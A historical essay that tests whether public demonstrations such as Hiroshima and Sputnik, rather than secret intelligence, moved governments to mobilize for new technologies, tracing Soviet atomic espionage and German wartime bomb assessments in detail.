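# Public demonstrations and secret intelligence as triggers of technological mobilization

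## The claim and how it can be tested

Technological mobilization is a government's commitment of money, people and authority to a technology. Two standard examples come from the Cold War. In August 1945, two weeks after an American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, the Soviet Union made building its own bomb a top national priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the United States reorganised much of its science and missile work. Both governments already had secret intelligence about these technologies but had not responded to it on that scale. Soviet agents had reported on British and American bomb research since 1941, and American analysts had forecast a Soviet satellite since 1955.

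The comparison suggests a general claim about what moves governments, which has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, only a public demonstration (a working example that outsiders can detect for themselves) brings full mobilization, and secret reports bring small programmes at most. According to a library catalogue's summary of Holloway (1994), *Stalin and the bomb*, Stalin launched a crash programme "only after" the Americans bombed Hiroshima and showed that the bomb could be built. In the weak form, a demonstration makes mobilization more likely and larger, though secret reports may sometimes be enough. One good counter-example is enough to refute the strong form, but testing the weak form requires comparing how often governments mobilize, and on what scale, across many cases.

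Some current interest in these cases comes from people thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, studied the wartime programmes for insights into AI and other transformative technologies. He also warned that these new technologies are not weapons and that companies may develop them, whereas governments developed the bomb.

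### Three grades of mobilization

Dating a mobilization requires first defining what counts as one. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin describes a similar problem with American forecasts of the Soviet bomb. He writes that forecasters kept agreeing on "five years" partly because few of them specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. Three grades of mobilization are enough here: attention, an exploratory programme and a crash programme. They can be distinguished by who takes charge, what priority the government officially assigns, and what happens to budget and staff.

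At the grade of attention, officials ask for briefings and set up committees, but they give nobody new authority and commit little money. President Roosevelt first responded this way to the 1939 warning letter from Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard. He set up a Uranium Committee, which Ord describes as badly run and short of resources. When the British sent their most advanced findings, the committee's head filed the report away without showing it to his scientists.

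An exploratory programme has a leader, a laboratory and instructions to find out whether the technology is possible, and it competes for people with the government's other work. Stalin signed a directive for such a programme in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge. By Ord's count, the project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. Holloway estimates in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that it had grown to about a thousand people, perhaps fewer, by early 1945. That May, its leaders asked for another 400.

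A crash programme has top national priority, and the government puts speed ahead of cost and competing projects. Ord dates the American programme to September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took over and the project received AA-1 priority, a claim on scarce wartime materials. The government spent about $15 million on the project in the three years before that month and about $1.8 billion in the three years after. In June 1944 the project employed a little over 125,000 people.

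The Soviet Union founded its equivalent on 20 August 1945, when the State Defense Committee (1945) ordered the creation of a nine-man Special Committee under Lavrentiy Beria, who already oversaw the secret police. The committee had its own staff and State Bank account. It could fix the funding and workforce of a new directorate for the atomic industry, and outside bodies needed special permission to interfere in the directorate's work or ask about it. The order moved the munitions minister from his post to run the directorate, and gave Beria ten days to recommend which institutes and factories it should absorb. According to official figures that Holloway cites, over 600,000 people were working on the project in some way by 1951, many of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Both governments also pursued several technical routes at once, which is wasteful unless time matters more than money.

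The American response to Sputnik is harder to judge. *“Sputnik-like” Events* (Lehman, 2016) lists new offices and agencies, including NASA, and a 271% rise in the National Science Foundation's budget in a single year. None of this meets the definition above of a crash programme. The Polaris missile submarine comes closer. The Navy took an attack submarine already under construction, cut it in two, inserted a section of missile tubes, and had missile submarines on patrol in 1960, about five years sooner than a new design would have allowed.

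### What a bomb and a satellite launcher involve

An atomic bomb depends on fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy nucleus and releases energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Uranium-235 can sustain an explosive chain reaction, but it makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so a plant has to separate the two by their slight difference in mass, repeating the step many times. Ord puts this work at about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. The alternative is plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor and can be extracted chemically because it is a different element. Even so, the American plutonium programme used some 500 tonnes of natural uranium and needed a remotely operated plant because the material was too radioactive to approach. Scientific research made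 up only 8% of the total cost. Producing kilograms of explosive therefore required an industry, and a government had to pay for most of it before knowing whether the bomb would work. Ord compares this to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only a high enough bid wins. Once somebody has exploded a bomb, other governments know that enough spending can produce one.

With rockets the inference runs from one machine to another. A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that its fall follows the curve of the earth, which in a low orbit takes about 7.8 kilometres a second. A long-range warhead needs somewhat less. If one ignores the air and the earth's rotation, the lowest launch speed *v* for a given range follows from

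*v*² = 2*gR* × sin(*θ*/2) / (1 + sin(*θ*/2)),

where *g* is gravity at the surface, *R* is the earth's radius and *θ* is the angle between launch point and target, measured at the earth's centre. For a range of 8,000 kilometres the answer is about 6.8 kilometres a second. So a rocket that can put a given weight into orbit has more than enough speed to throw the same weight between continents. The weight matters a good deal. Vanguard I, an early American satellite, weighed about three pounds, and orbiting it proved little about carrying a warhead. Sputnik weighed about 180 pounds, and the second Sputnik, a month later, 1,121. Its launcher was in fact a weapon. The Presidential Library's *The first soviet intercontinental ballistic rocket R-7 launched*, a Russian account, describes the R-7 as a military rocket with enough power to spare for satellites. An orbit leaves other questions open,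 such as whether a warhead would survive re-entry or land near its target. Sputnik was thus direct proof of a satellite and strong but indirect evidence of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM).

### Proof and publicity

Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb could be built and made that fact common knowledge, meaning that everyone knew it and knew that others knew it, so no government could plausibly deny it. The claim about demonstrations combines these two effects, although they influence different people. Proof that a technology is possible resolves planners' doubts about whether the money will be wasted. Publicity brings in allies, opponents and voters, who can make inaction politically damaging for a leader whatever the planners think. If proof triggers mobilization, privately showing a device to a few officials should persuade them to act. If publicity triggers it, a widely publicized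 announcement might succeed even if no device is shown.

Sorting events by both properties gives four cells:

| | Report | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret** | Soviet espionage on the British and American bomb projects, from 1941 | The cavity magnetron, shown to American officials in September 1940 |
| **Public** | The Soviet announcement of an ICBM test, August 1957 | Hiroshima, August 1945 |

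The magnetron is the case of proof without publicity. It was a vacuum tube that generated powerful microwaves, which made compact, high-resolution radar possible. *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* (Brittain, 1985) recounts that the British hesitated to share it for fear that German intelligence would get the design. According to the Imperial War Museums, a British mission galvanised the Americans into action when it showed the magnetron to their National Defense Research Committee, and manufacture soon followed. However, the Americans received a working device from a friendly country, ready to copy, so they did not have to build an industry on a guess.

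The Soviet ICBM announcement is the reverse case, because it was public but unproven. TASS's *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957) declared that a multi-stage rocket had flown a huge distance and landed where intended, and that rockets could now reach "any region of the globe". The American Army Secretary, Wilber Brucker, played this down, calling the rocket a research test vehicle that was a long way from an operational one, according to *Spectacular Success* (1957), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The intelligence agencies were less dismissive but could not determine whether the claim was true. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the National Security Council's meeting of 12 September, Allen Dulles, the head of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), told the council that he could not say for certain that the Soviets had tested such a missile. Some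 facts supported the claim, but some of the activity he would have expected to see was missing. By 23 September his analysts thought that the Soviets had probably flown missiles, of unknown range and accuracy. A separate CIA assessment noted that past Soviet statements of this type had generally rested on real performance or assured capability. These responses all count as attention, in the sense given above, and the response stayed at that level for the five or so weeks before Sputnik.

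Announcements have a weakness as evidence because a government can announce a technology it does not have. In November 1947, almost two years before the first Soviet test, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the secret of the atomic bomb "has long ceased to be a secret". Gordin points out that a bluff suited Moscow, which wanted to deter an American attack until it had a bomb.

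Secret reports face a different difficulty. Cynthia Grabo, a warning analyst for the American Department of Defense for thirty years, argues in *Warning Intelligence* that a warning is useless until it reaches the decision-maker and convinces him, and that he must trust its source enough to act. A report can therefore fail because it never arrives, or because its reader suspects a trick, as Beria did with some of his British sources. It can also fail because the reader believes it but does not think the event important. Grabo also distinguishes strategic warning, which comes early enough for leaders to take countermeasures, from tactical warning, which comes when an attack is imminent or already under way. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) applies this distinction to technology: strategic warning is foreknowledge of what a rival can do or plans to do, and tactical warning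 adds the date. By that standard, Eisenhower had strategic warning of Sputnik but no firm tactical warning, and his view of a Soviet satellite was close to indifference. A demonstration overcomes such indifference only if it changes the event's consequences for the decision-maker.

### What would count against the claim

A crash programme begun on secret reports alone would be the clearest evidence against the strong form of the claim, and the Manhattan Project looks like one. Nobody had built an atomic bomb in September 1942, and the American government acted on calculations, many of them British, and on fear of a German bomb. The strong form is therefore already false as a rule for all governments. A defender can narrow it to governments that start out sceptical or that are following a rival known to be ahead, and the Soviet case fits that version better.

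In July 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD reported that a uranium bomb was feasible within a few years. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Churchill decided to build the bomb because of the report, and that Roosevelt, briefed in October, told his scientists to go ahead and explore. He said Moscow obtained a copy the same month, but nobody there did anything with it. All three governments had the same secret report and none had a demonstration, so something other than the form of the evidence must explain why they responded differently.

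Public demonstrations that changed little would also be evidence against the claim, especially against the idea that a demonstration is sufficient to trigger mobilization. Hiroshima revealed the atomic age to the world "in one blinding flash", as the US Army's historian, Morton, wrote in *The Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb*, and every government saw it. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz considered what it would take for Russia, France, China, Argentina, Sweden or Switzerland to make atomic weapons. Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland never made them. All six countries had the same public proof that the bomb worked, but they had different enemies, industries and access to uranium.

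War or scarcity explains some delays better than disbelief does. When the MAUD report reached Moscow, the German army was driving on the city, and a weapon three years off was a poor use of physicists. These explanations can be separated by looking for a period when the obstacle has lifted but the demonstration has not yet come. The Soviet record has a short one, between Germany's surrender in May 1945 and Hiroshima in August. In May the project's leaders asked for 400 people to expand laboratory work. In August, after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme, although the country was still in ruins and he had no idea where the uranium would come from. That favours Hiroshima over scarcity as the cause. It is weaker evidence against the war, because the interval was only three months, Stalin spent it moving half a million troops east to fight Japan, and Japan surrendered between the bombing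 and the decree. War was not a complete bar, however. According to the New York Review of Books, in a discussion of Holloway's book, Stalin was already thinking seriously about resuming nuclear research in 1942, while the Germans were still advancing.

The choice of cases can bias the result before any of these tests begins. Grabo remarks that successful warnings often pass unnoticed, even inside the government, because a disaster that does not happen attracts no attention. Anyone who starts from famous shocks and works backwards will find that ignored reports preceded most of them. A fairer sample would start from the reports, including those that officials read, believed and quietly acted on.

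## Soviet espionage and the atomic bomb, 1941 to 1945

Between 1941 and 1945 the Soviet government received accurate secret reports about the atomic bomb and acted on only some of them. Soviet physicists could have judged these reports from the start. Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had studied nuclear chain reactions since 1939, and in 1941 they calculated that about ten kilograms of fissile material would be enough for a bomb. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that they took their method from a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham. Peierls used the same paper for the secret memorandum that led Britain to set up the MAUD committee. The committee's own figure was 25 pounds, or about 11 kilograms. Germany invaded in June 1941, before Khariton and Zeldovich could publish, and most Soviet physicists went into war work.

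### From the first reports to a laboratory

John Cairncross, a British official and one of the five Soviet agents known as the Cambridge Five, almost certainly passed the MAUD report to the Soviets. Anatoly Gorsky, an intelligence officer at the Soviet embassy in London, sent it to Moscow. By 10 October 1941, secret police analysts had summarised the British findings, and one department had written to Beria about the need to organise similar work in the Soviet Union. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) lists both documents in its references. Beria thus had a case for action within days, but the government took almost a year to start a programme.

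Meanwhile, early in 1942, the Soviet officer Ilya Starinov brought in a notebook that Soviet forces had captured from a German officer and that listed materials needed for an atomic bomb. In April the physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin. He had noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics, and he correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. He had already failed to persuade his colleagues and several officials, and according to The New York Review of Books, his letter probably would not have changed anything by itself. Holloway says that information about German work reached Stalin by a different route from the Cambridge agents' reports, and he may be referring to the notebook.

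On 28 September 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, Stalin signed a State Defense Committee order telling the Soviet Academy of Sciences to resume research on fission. The order, archived as *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942) and wrongly attributed there to Ukraine, gave the Academy until 1 April 1943 to report on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Two institutes were to separate enough uranium-235 for laboratory research, and a factory in Kazan was to build an experimental centrifuge designed by the physicist Fritz Lange. The order set no budget and did not give the work priority over the war.

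Kovalchuk and colleagues describe a memorandum from Beria to Stalin as background to this decision, but their reference dates it to 6 October, eight days after the order. Stalin therefore seems to have acted on the scientists' advice and other intelligence before Beria formally made the case. Secret reports, together with Flerov's inference from what the journals had stopped publishing, were enough to start an exploratory programme without any demonstration.

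The programme was late from the start. Lange's design was due on 20 October, but a report from the Council of People's Commissars of the USSR to Molotov, who supervised the work, gave December as its completion date. In February 1943, a second order confirmed Kurchatov as scientific leader and moved the deadline for the feasibility report from 1 April to July. The Academy founded Laboratory No. 2 on 12 April, after the original deadline had passed.

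Officials first showed Kurchatov the stolen papers, including the MAUD report, in October or November 1942. He judged that very good physicists had written the report and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. On 27 November he advised Molotov to set up a special committee on uranium under the State Defense Committee, with leading scientists as members. Stalin did not create such a committee until August 1945, so lack of a plan does not explain the delay of almost three years.

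By mid-1943 Kurchatov was reporting on 237 documents about plutonium and enriched uranium. He told Mikhail Pervukhin, a deputy head of the government, that espionage had let his scientists bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the work. He could not tell them where the information came from, so he presented it as his own suggestions. Many believed another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and Kurchatov gained a great reputation for intuition.

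### What the laboratory asked for and received

Kurchatov began with 20 kilograms of uranium, a gram of radium, two lathes, 30,000 roubles and ten apartments. In July 1943 he told Molotov that the country needed to accumulate 100 tonnes of uranium during 1944 and 1945. In April 1944 the government ordered 500 kilograms of uranium metal for that year, 0.5 per cent of the amount he had said was needed. It also promised the laboratory tens of tonnes of graphite, which slows neutrons in a reactor to help sustain the chain reaction.

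Later intelligence made the gap between Soviet and foreign work more obvious to Kurchatov. In September 1944 he spent a month studying about 3,000 pages of new material. He then told Beria that scientists abroad were working on a scale that had "never been seen in the history of world science", while the Soviet situation remained "completely unsatisfactory" (Kurchatov, 1944, *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*). He complained of poor supplies of raw material, a lack of unified leadership, and organisations that underestimated the problem. On 3 December the State Defense Committee transferred oversight from Molotov to Beria, and the work sped up. Holloway adds that Beria was always looking for more to control, so his ambition may have contributed to the transfer along with Kurchatov's letter.

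The most detailed reports came from Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team there, reported that plutonium made in a reactor releases neutrons spontaneously, a property Soviet scientists could not have measured themselves. If a bomb brings two pieces of plutonium together too slowly, these neutrons start the chain reaction early and the bomb loses most of its explosive force. The solution was implosion, in which shaped charges compress a plutonium core from all sides at once. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, separately gave Soviet intelligence information about implosion. By June 1945 Fuchs had supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, a month before the Americans tested one.

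Agents also reported that the Americans would test a plutonium device around 10 July and expected a yield of 5 kilotons, equal to 5,000 tons of TNT. Holloway thinks officials probably gave Stalin this report shortly before he left for the Allied conference at Potsdam. By then Stalin had known about the American project for years and had signed several papers enlarging his own. The Soviet project was still small. In May its leaders had asked for 400 more people, including support staff.

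### Potsdam and Hiroshima

The Americans tested their device on 16 July 1945. President Truman told Stalin at Potsdam on 24 July that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Witnesses disagree about Stalin's reply. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014) quotes Truman's recollection that Stalin was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, heard Stalin say only thank you. Stalin's interpreter said that Stalin nodded and did not speak.

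After Truman spoke to him, Stalin talked of speeding up the atomic project, according to the memoirs of three Soviet participants, Molotov, Marshal Georgy Zhukov and the diplomat Andrei Gromyko. The museum quotes him as saying, "We've got to work on Kurchatov and hurry things up." On this evidence, private news of a successful test was already enough to produce a new order. The New York Review of Books, however, reports uncertainty about whether Stalin understood what Truman had told him. It also gives little weight to a Russian historian's claim to have overheard Stalin send a message to accelerate the work, because the historian's book contains many serious errors.

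The timing of the Soviet attack on Japan helps test these recollections. At the Yalta conference in February, the Allies had promised Stalin territory and rights in the Far East if he joined the war. He risked losing these if Japan surrendered before he entered. A leader who expected the bomb to end the war quickly would have hurried, but Holloway points out that after talking to Truman, Stalin kept to his planned date of 10 August. He brought the attack forward by 48 hours only after Hiroshima. Holloway concludes that the bombing surprised Stalin.

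Stalin could, however, have believed that the bomb worked without knowing that the Americans were about to use it. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about Holloway's book, says Fuchs had reported a plan to use the bomb against Japan if the test succeeded. In 2018 Holloway said he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew of such a plan. His later statement deserves more weight because Russia had declassified a great deal in the meantime. If he is right, Stalin learned something about American intentions from Hiroshima that his agents had not told him. The effect of the bomb was also larger than they had led him to expect. It destroyed a city with an explosion equivalent to about 15 kilotons, three times the forecast for the July test.

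The decree creating the crash programme came 14 days after Hiroshima and 27 days after Truman's remark. These dates alone do not rule out that Stalin began preparing it at Potsdam. But the evidence for an earlier start comes mainly from memoirs, while the decision to change the date of the Soviet attack on Japan is one that historians can place after Hiroshima.

### The crash programme and the first test

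The decree of 20 August 1945 allowed the atomic project to draw on resources from across the Soviet state. In it, the State Defense Committee put Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of economic planning, on the Special Committee and told him to create a unit in the planning agency to carry out the Special Committee's assignments. The decree exempted the new atomic directorate from registering its staff with the financial authorities. It directed the Special Committee to look for uranium at home and abroad, including in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. It also put Beria in charge of all atomic espionage, with instructions to obtain fuller technical and economic information. The government wanted more secret intelligence after the public demonstration of the bomb because it now had an industry that could use it.

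| | Before August 1945 | After August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| **In charge** | Molotov, then Beria from December 1944 | The Special Committee under Beria, answering to Stalin |
| **People** | About 100 at Laboratory No. 2 in January 1944; perhaps 1,000 on the whole project in early 1945 | More than 600,000 by 1951 |
| **Money** | 4 million roubles for the laboratory in 1944 | Amounts set by the Special Committee, under a separate budget heading |
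| **Uranium** | 500 kilograms of metal ordered for 1944 | Nearly 50 tonnes in the first reactor, December 1946 |

On 25 January 1946, Stalin met Kurchatov for about an hour, with Beria and Molotov present. *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1946) records that Stalin said small-scale work was not worth the effort and that the project should proceed "on a Russian scale". He promised the broadest help and did not want Kurchatov to look for the cheapest methods. He also said that several thousand scientists could have country houses and cars. In one line of the English translation, Stalin says that the work need not go quickly, but this is probably a mistranslation, because the same notes include a request for a list of everything needed to speed it up.

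About half of the people in the 1951 figures worked on uranium supply. Some 200,000 mined in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 prospected or mined in the Soviet Union, where the mines used prison labour. About 200,000 more worked in construction. The remaining 100,000 worked at the weapons laboratory and the plants that produced plutonium and enriched uranium.

Kurchatov started the experimental reactor on 25 December 1946. A production reactor in the Urals reached its planned power in June 1948, and plants to extract plutonium and turn it into metal followed over the next eight months. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, but the first test took place on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft soon detected the radioactive debris.

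Espionage affected the design of the Soviet bomb throughout. In a resolution, the USSR Council of Ministers (1946) planned analogues of two American bombs, the plutonium device tested in July 1945 and the uranium bomb used on Hiroshima. Khariton, who led the design work, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly. His team still checked everything itself because it could not be certain that Fuchs's description was reliable.

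Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme range from six months to three years. Kovalchuk and colleagues put it at about a year, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History at between six months and two years. Carnegie Quarterly reports that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without information about the American one, which implies a saving of two or three years. All these estimates measure the time saved once Stalin was willing to spend heavily on a crash programme.

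### Why the wartime effort stayed small

Suspicion that the information was planted best explains the first year. An intelligence officer wrote to a colleague that Beria had suspected from the beginning that the enemy was trying to draw the Soviet Union into "huge expenditures of resources and effort on work which had no future". Holloway says Beria found the Cambridge agents' material too good to be true. Kovalchuk and colleagues claim instead that Beria treated the reports "with the utmost care", but their account is an anniversary history from the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory, and it dates the start of the Manhattan Project two years too early.

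Distrust is a weaker explanation for the small size of the Soviet programme in the later years of the war. From November 1942 the government had Kurchatov's judgement that the physics in the intelligence papers was sound, and it enlarged the project. Hiroshima removed the suspicion that atomic research had no future, but Beria continued to distrust his scientists. When he saw the first reactor running, he asked how he could be sure that it was working. At the 1949 test he asked a physicist who had observed the American tests of 1946 whether the explosion looked the same. Since he ran a crash programme anyway, distrust alone cannot have kept the wartime programme small.

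Those who doubted that a Soviet bomb was feasible mostly doubted that it could be built in time for the war. Molotov considered the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa for Kurchatov's job, and Kapitsa told him that the bomb was a matter for the future and "wasn't a weapon of this war". Kurchatov himself was reluctant to take charge because he did not see how the project could help defeat Germany. The later record supports these doubts. After August 1945, the Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb, even with peace at home, an American design and top priority. At the same pace, a project begun when the MAUD report arrived would have finished in October 1945, after both Germany and Japan had surrendered, and the work would surely have gone more slowly during the invasion.

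Restraint was therefore defensible even for somebody who believed the reports. A summary of Holloway in *Stalin and Intelligence* reaches a similar verdict. It finds that Stalin kept his distance from his intelligence services' findings on both the German invasion of 1941 and the bomb. His judgement nearly led to disaster in 1941, but on the bomb it was "undoubtedly correct".

Politicians remained unsure longer than physicists about whether a bomb could work at all. Kurchatov could compare the stolen calculations with Soviet ones. Stalin and Beria had to rely on his opinion, and their own secrecy rules prevented most other scientists from reading the papers and confirming it. Kurchatov learned comparatively little about the design from Hiroshima, because Fuchs had already described it, but the bombing confirmed to Stalin what Kurchatov had been telling the government since 1942.

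The Soviet bomb project was short of people. Kurchatov asked Pervukhin to help get one physicist, Veniamin Kelman, out of the army, and the army released him only in December 1945. Laboratories also lacked cyclotrons, the particle accelerators that physicists needed for experiments. Even so, the project's capacity depended partly on Stalin's priorities. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and devastated the country's European regions, yet he told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. The government began demobilizing troops and converting factories to civilian production in May and June 1945, so some capacity was becoming free before Hiroshima, but Stalin did not give the bomb project priority in using it.

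Lack of uranium held the scientists back more than anything else in the laboratory. By early 1944 they had finished their theoretical work and needed raw material to go further. Kurchatov had started with 20 kilograms of uranium, too little for a reactor even with full confidence in the stolen reports. The first reactor eventually used about 2,500 times that amount.

Stalin launched a crash programme in August 1945 despite the same shortage of uranium. The Soviet Union had undeveloped deposits in Central Asia, and prospectors found the large East German deposits only in 1946. According to Holloway, uranium turned up in many places once governments made finding it a priority. The wartime shortage was therefore partly a result of the project's low priority and cannot fully explain it. The shortage does explain why an earlier crash programme might have spent its first years finding and mining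 uranium.

### Hiroshima and the end of the war

In Holloway's reading, the bomb's success, unexpected power and effect on a Japanese city all pushed Stalin towards the crash programme. Its political consequences were especially important, because Stalin did not expect the United States to attack soon. He thought another world war might come in twenty or thirty years, but feared that Washington would use its monopoly of the bomb to dictate the peace settlement in the meantime. The Soviet government therefore set out to build a bomb as fast as possible, while showing in negotiations that it could not be intimidated.

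Stalin did not slow the bomb programme when secret intelligence was reassuring. Fuchs's information showed that the Americans had few bombs. Their stockpile was only nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, far too few to seriously threaten a country the size of the Soviet Union. Holloway also believes that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Truman had told him openly about the American one before using it. If so, a Soviet bomb programme of some kind did not depend on a public explosion, though one this large and fast may have.

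Other accounts place the turning point earlier and give more weight to practical conditions. Lev Ryabev, the last head of the Soviet ministry responsible for nuclear weapons, dated it to December 1944, when Beria took control. The staff figures fit rapid growth around that time, though the count of 100 covers one laboratory and the estimate of 1,000 covers the whole project. On 15 May 1945, days after Germany surrendered, the State Defense Committee ordered increases in uranium production and set a deadline for completing a new institute in Moscow to extract the metal from ore.

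Victory over Germany also gave the Soviet Union access to German uranium. In the same month a Soviet mission went to Germany, where Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, found 100 tonnes of uranium oxide, in principle more than enough for the first reactor. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that the find had saved a year in building the reactor. Kovalchuk and colleagues credit espionage with saving the same amount of time on the entire bomb. The programme would have had the German uranium even without Hiroshima.

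These preparations make Hiroshima look less like the sudden start of the Soviet bomb project, but they were not a crash programme. Kurchatov and Beria were still asking mainly for a larger laboratory. The end of the war in Europe increased what the Soviet Union could spend on a bomb, but Hiroshima better explains how much of this Stalin decided to spend and when he decided.

The size of the effect is harder to judge, because nobody can know how Stalin would have responded to a successful American bomb in 1943, or what he would have done in 1946 without Hiroshima. In 1943, German armies were still on Soviet territory, and he might have had to keep the project small whatever he believed. After 1945, he also invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet propulsion to prepare for a future war, and an atomic project would probably have grown alongside them even without Hiroshima. The comparison is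 imperfect, because other countries had already used those technologies in the war and Stalin knew they worked. Soviet officials, however, called the bomb "Problem Number One" in internal documents.

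## German assessments of the bomb, 1939 to 1945

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the German army had a uranium project within weeks of the outbreak of war. In 1942 the government decided not to attempt a bomb for use in that war. It relied mainly on its own physicists' judgments of whether Germany could build one and how long that would take, and knew little about the American project. Soviet spies supplied information about both a rival's work and the feasibility of a bomb, because the country they reported on was ahead.

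### The army's uranium project

Paul Harteck, a Hamburg chemist who advised the army on explosives, wrote to the army about fission in April 1939. It took four months to reply (Kant 2002, *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*). Harteck later said he went to the War Office because it had money and nobody was supporting pure science. In September Army Ordnance, the army's weapons office, summoned physicists to Berlin and told them that the military was interested in nuclear energy, including for new weapons. It took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics, put its own physicist Kurt Diebner in charge, and asked Werner Heisenberg, probably the leading theoretical physicist still in Germany, to work out the theory.

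This exploratory programme began three years before Stalin ordered one, and it too began without a demonstration. It stayed small, and Kant puts the number of scientists at not much more than 70 to 100, spread across universities and institutes. The Post Ministry paid for a separate group, which at times had some ambition to build a bomb but achieved little.

The physicists soon told the army how a bomb might work. In December 1939 Heisenberg reported that nearly pure uranium-235 would make an explosive several powers of ten stronger than any existing one. In July 1940 his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker pointed out that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element that could also be used as an explosive. *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (Walker 2005), based partly on papers that the Soviets had seized in Berlin, describes a patent application that Weizsäcker made by the summer of 1941.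 Weizsäcker proposed a bomb that would bring together enough "element 94", now called plutonium, for most of the neutrons to cause further fissions.

### The decisions of 1942

While Germany was winning, the army did not need a new kind of weapon and did not ask when it could have one. That changed when the advance on Moscow stalled, and on 5 December 1941 Army Ordnance called in the directors of the institutes and asked about a timetable for the first time. A week earlier, Heisenberg had told Army Ordnance, without mentioning explosives, that a first reactor would need 5 to 10 tonnes of uranium metal and the same amount of heavy water, which slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Germany could not produce heavy water on a large scale in 1942 without many more workers.

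Diebner and his colleagues wrote a longer review in February 1942, estimating that a bomb would need about 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive material, a range that includes the MAUD committee's figure. They thought separating uranium-235 was certainly possible in principle but technically very difficult. Plutonium was the alternative, but they could not test it until they had a working reactor, and they did not know how much a reactor would produce.

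Army Ordnance concluded that neither side could win the war with nuclear weapons and that a civilian body should take over the research. The army immediately called up Harteck and Weizsäcker for military service, and Heisenberg and a colleague had to use their connections among senior officers to get the orders withdrawn. The physicists now had to persuade someone else that their work mattered, or risk losing their exemptions.

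Heisenberg tried to do this on 26 February in a lecture to leading figures from politics and industry. He later said he had pitched it at the level of a Reich minister. He compared neutrons to a population in which fission was marriage and absorption was death. In ordinary uranium, deaths far outnumber births, so the population dies out. In pure uranium-235, almost no neutrons die, and if the lump is large enough to keep most of them from escaping, they multiply rapidly. Fission of a tonne would release about 15 trillion kilocalories, equal to some 15 million tons of TNT. He called uranium-235 an explosive of "quite unimaginable effect" but said it was very hard to obtain. He also explained the plutonium route and suggested that reactors could drive submarines, since they use no oxygen. *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (Heisenberg and Cassidy, 1995) presents the talk as proof that he understood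 the basics of obtaining material for a bomb.

According to Kant, the audience learned that a reactor and a bomb were both possible but that neither would be usable within about a year. The army's representatives gave up on getting a bomb during the war. The Reich Research Council, a civilian funding body, took over the project because nuclear energy looked important for the future.

Albert Speer, the armaments minister, heard Heisenberg speak on 4 June. This time Heisenberg was more guarded about weapons. He said it did "not appear impossible" that a reactor might one day lead to explosives a million times as powerful as existing ones. He stressed American competition and reported progress in Leipzig, where an experiment with 600 kilograms of uranium metal and 150 litres of heavy water had multiplied neutrons. He said an arrangement three to six times as wide should sustain a chain reaction,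 and added that if the war with America lasted several more years, atomic energy might suddenly decide it.

German physicists told Speer that with the resources at hand they could not build a bomb in less than three to five years, according to the introduction to *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* in the online collection German History in Documents and Images (GHDI). The government gave up only the attempt to have a bomb in time for the war, and work on a reactor went on. According to the GHDI introduction, the government scrapped the project after the meeting with Speer. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* also treats that meeting as decisive, but the army had already made its judgement in February.

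### Money and people

In the passages of the June talk that Walker prints, Heisenberg did not ask Speer for a specific sum or number of workers. He said in 1945 that the project had first received large funds in the spring of 1942, after he and his colleagues convinced Bernhard Rust, the education minister, that they had "absolutely definite proof that it could be done". He did not give the amount, but Harteck's complaint about heavy water gives some idea of the scale. Harteck said that the available production methods cost between 50 pfennigs and 2 marks a gram, and that officials kept arguing because nobody would spend 10 million marks, about $4 million at the official exchange rate, if 3 million might be enough.

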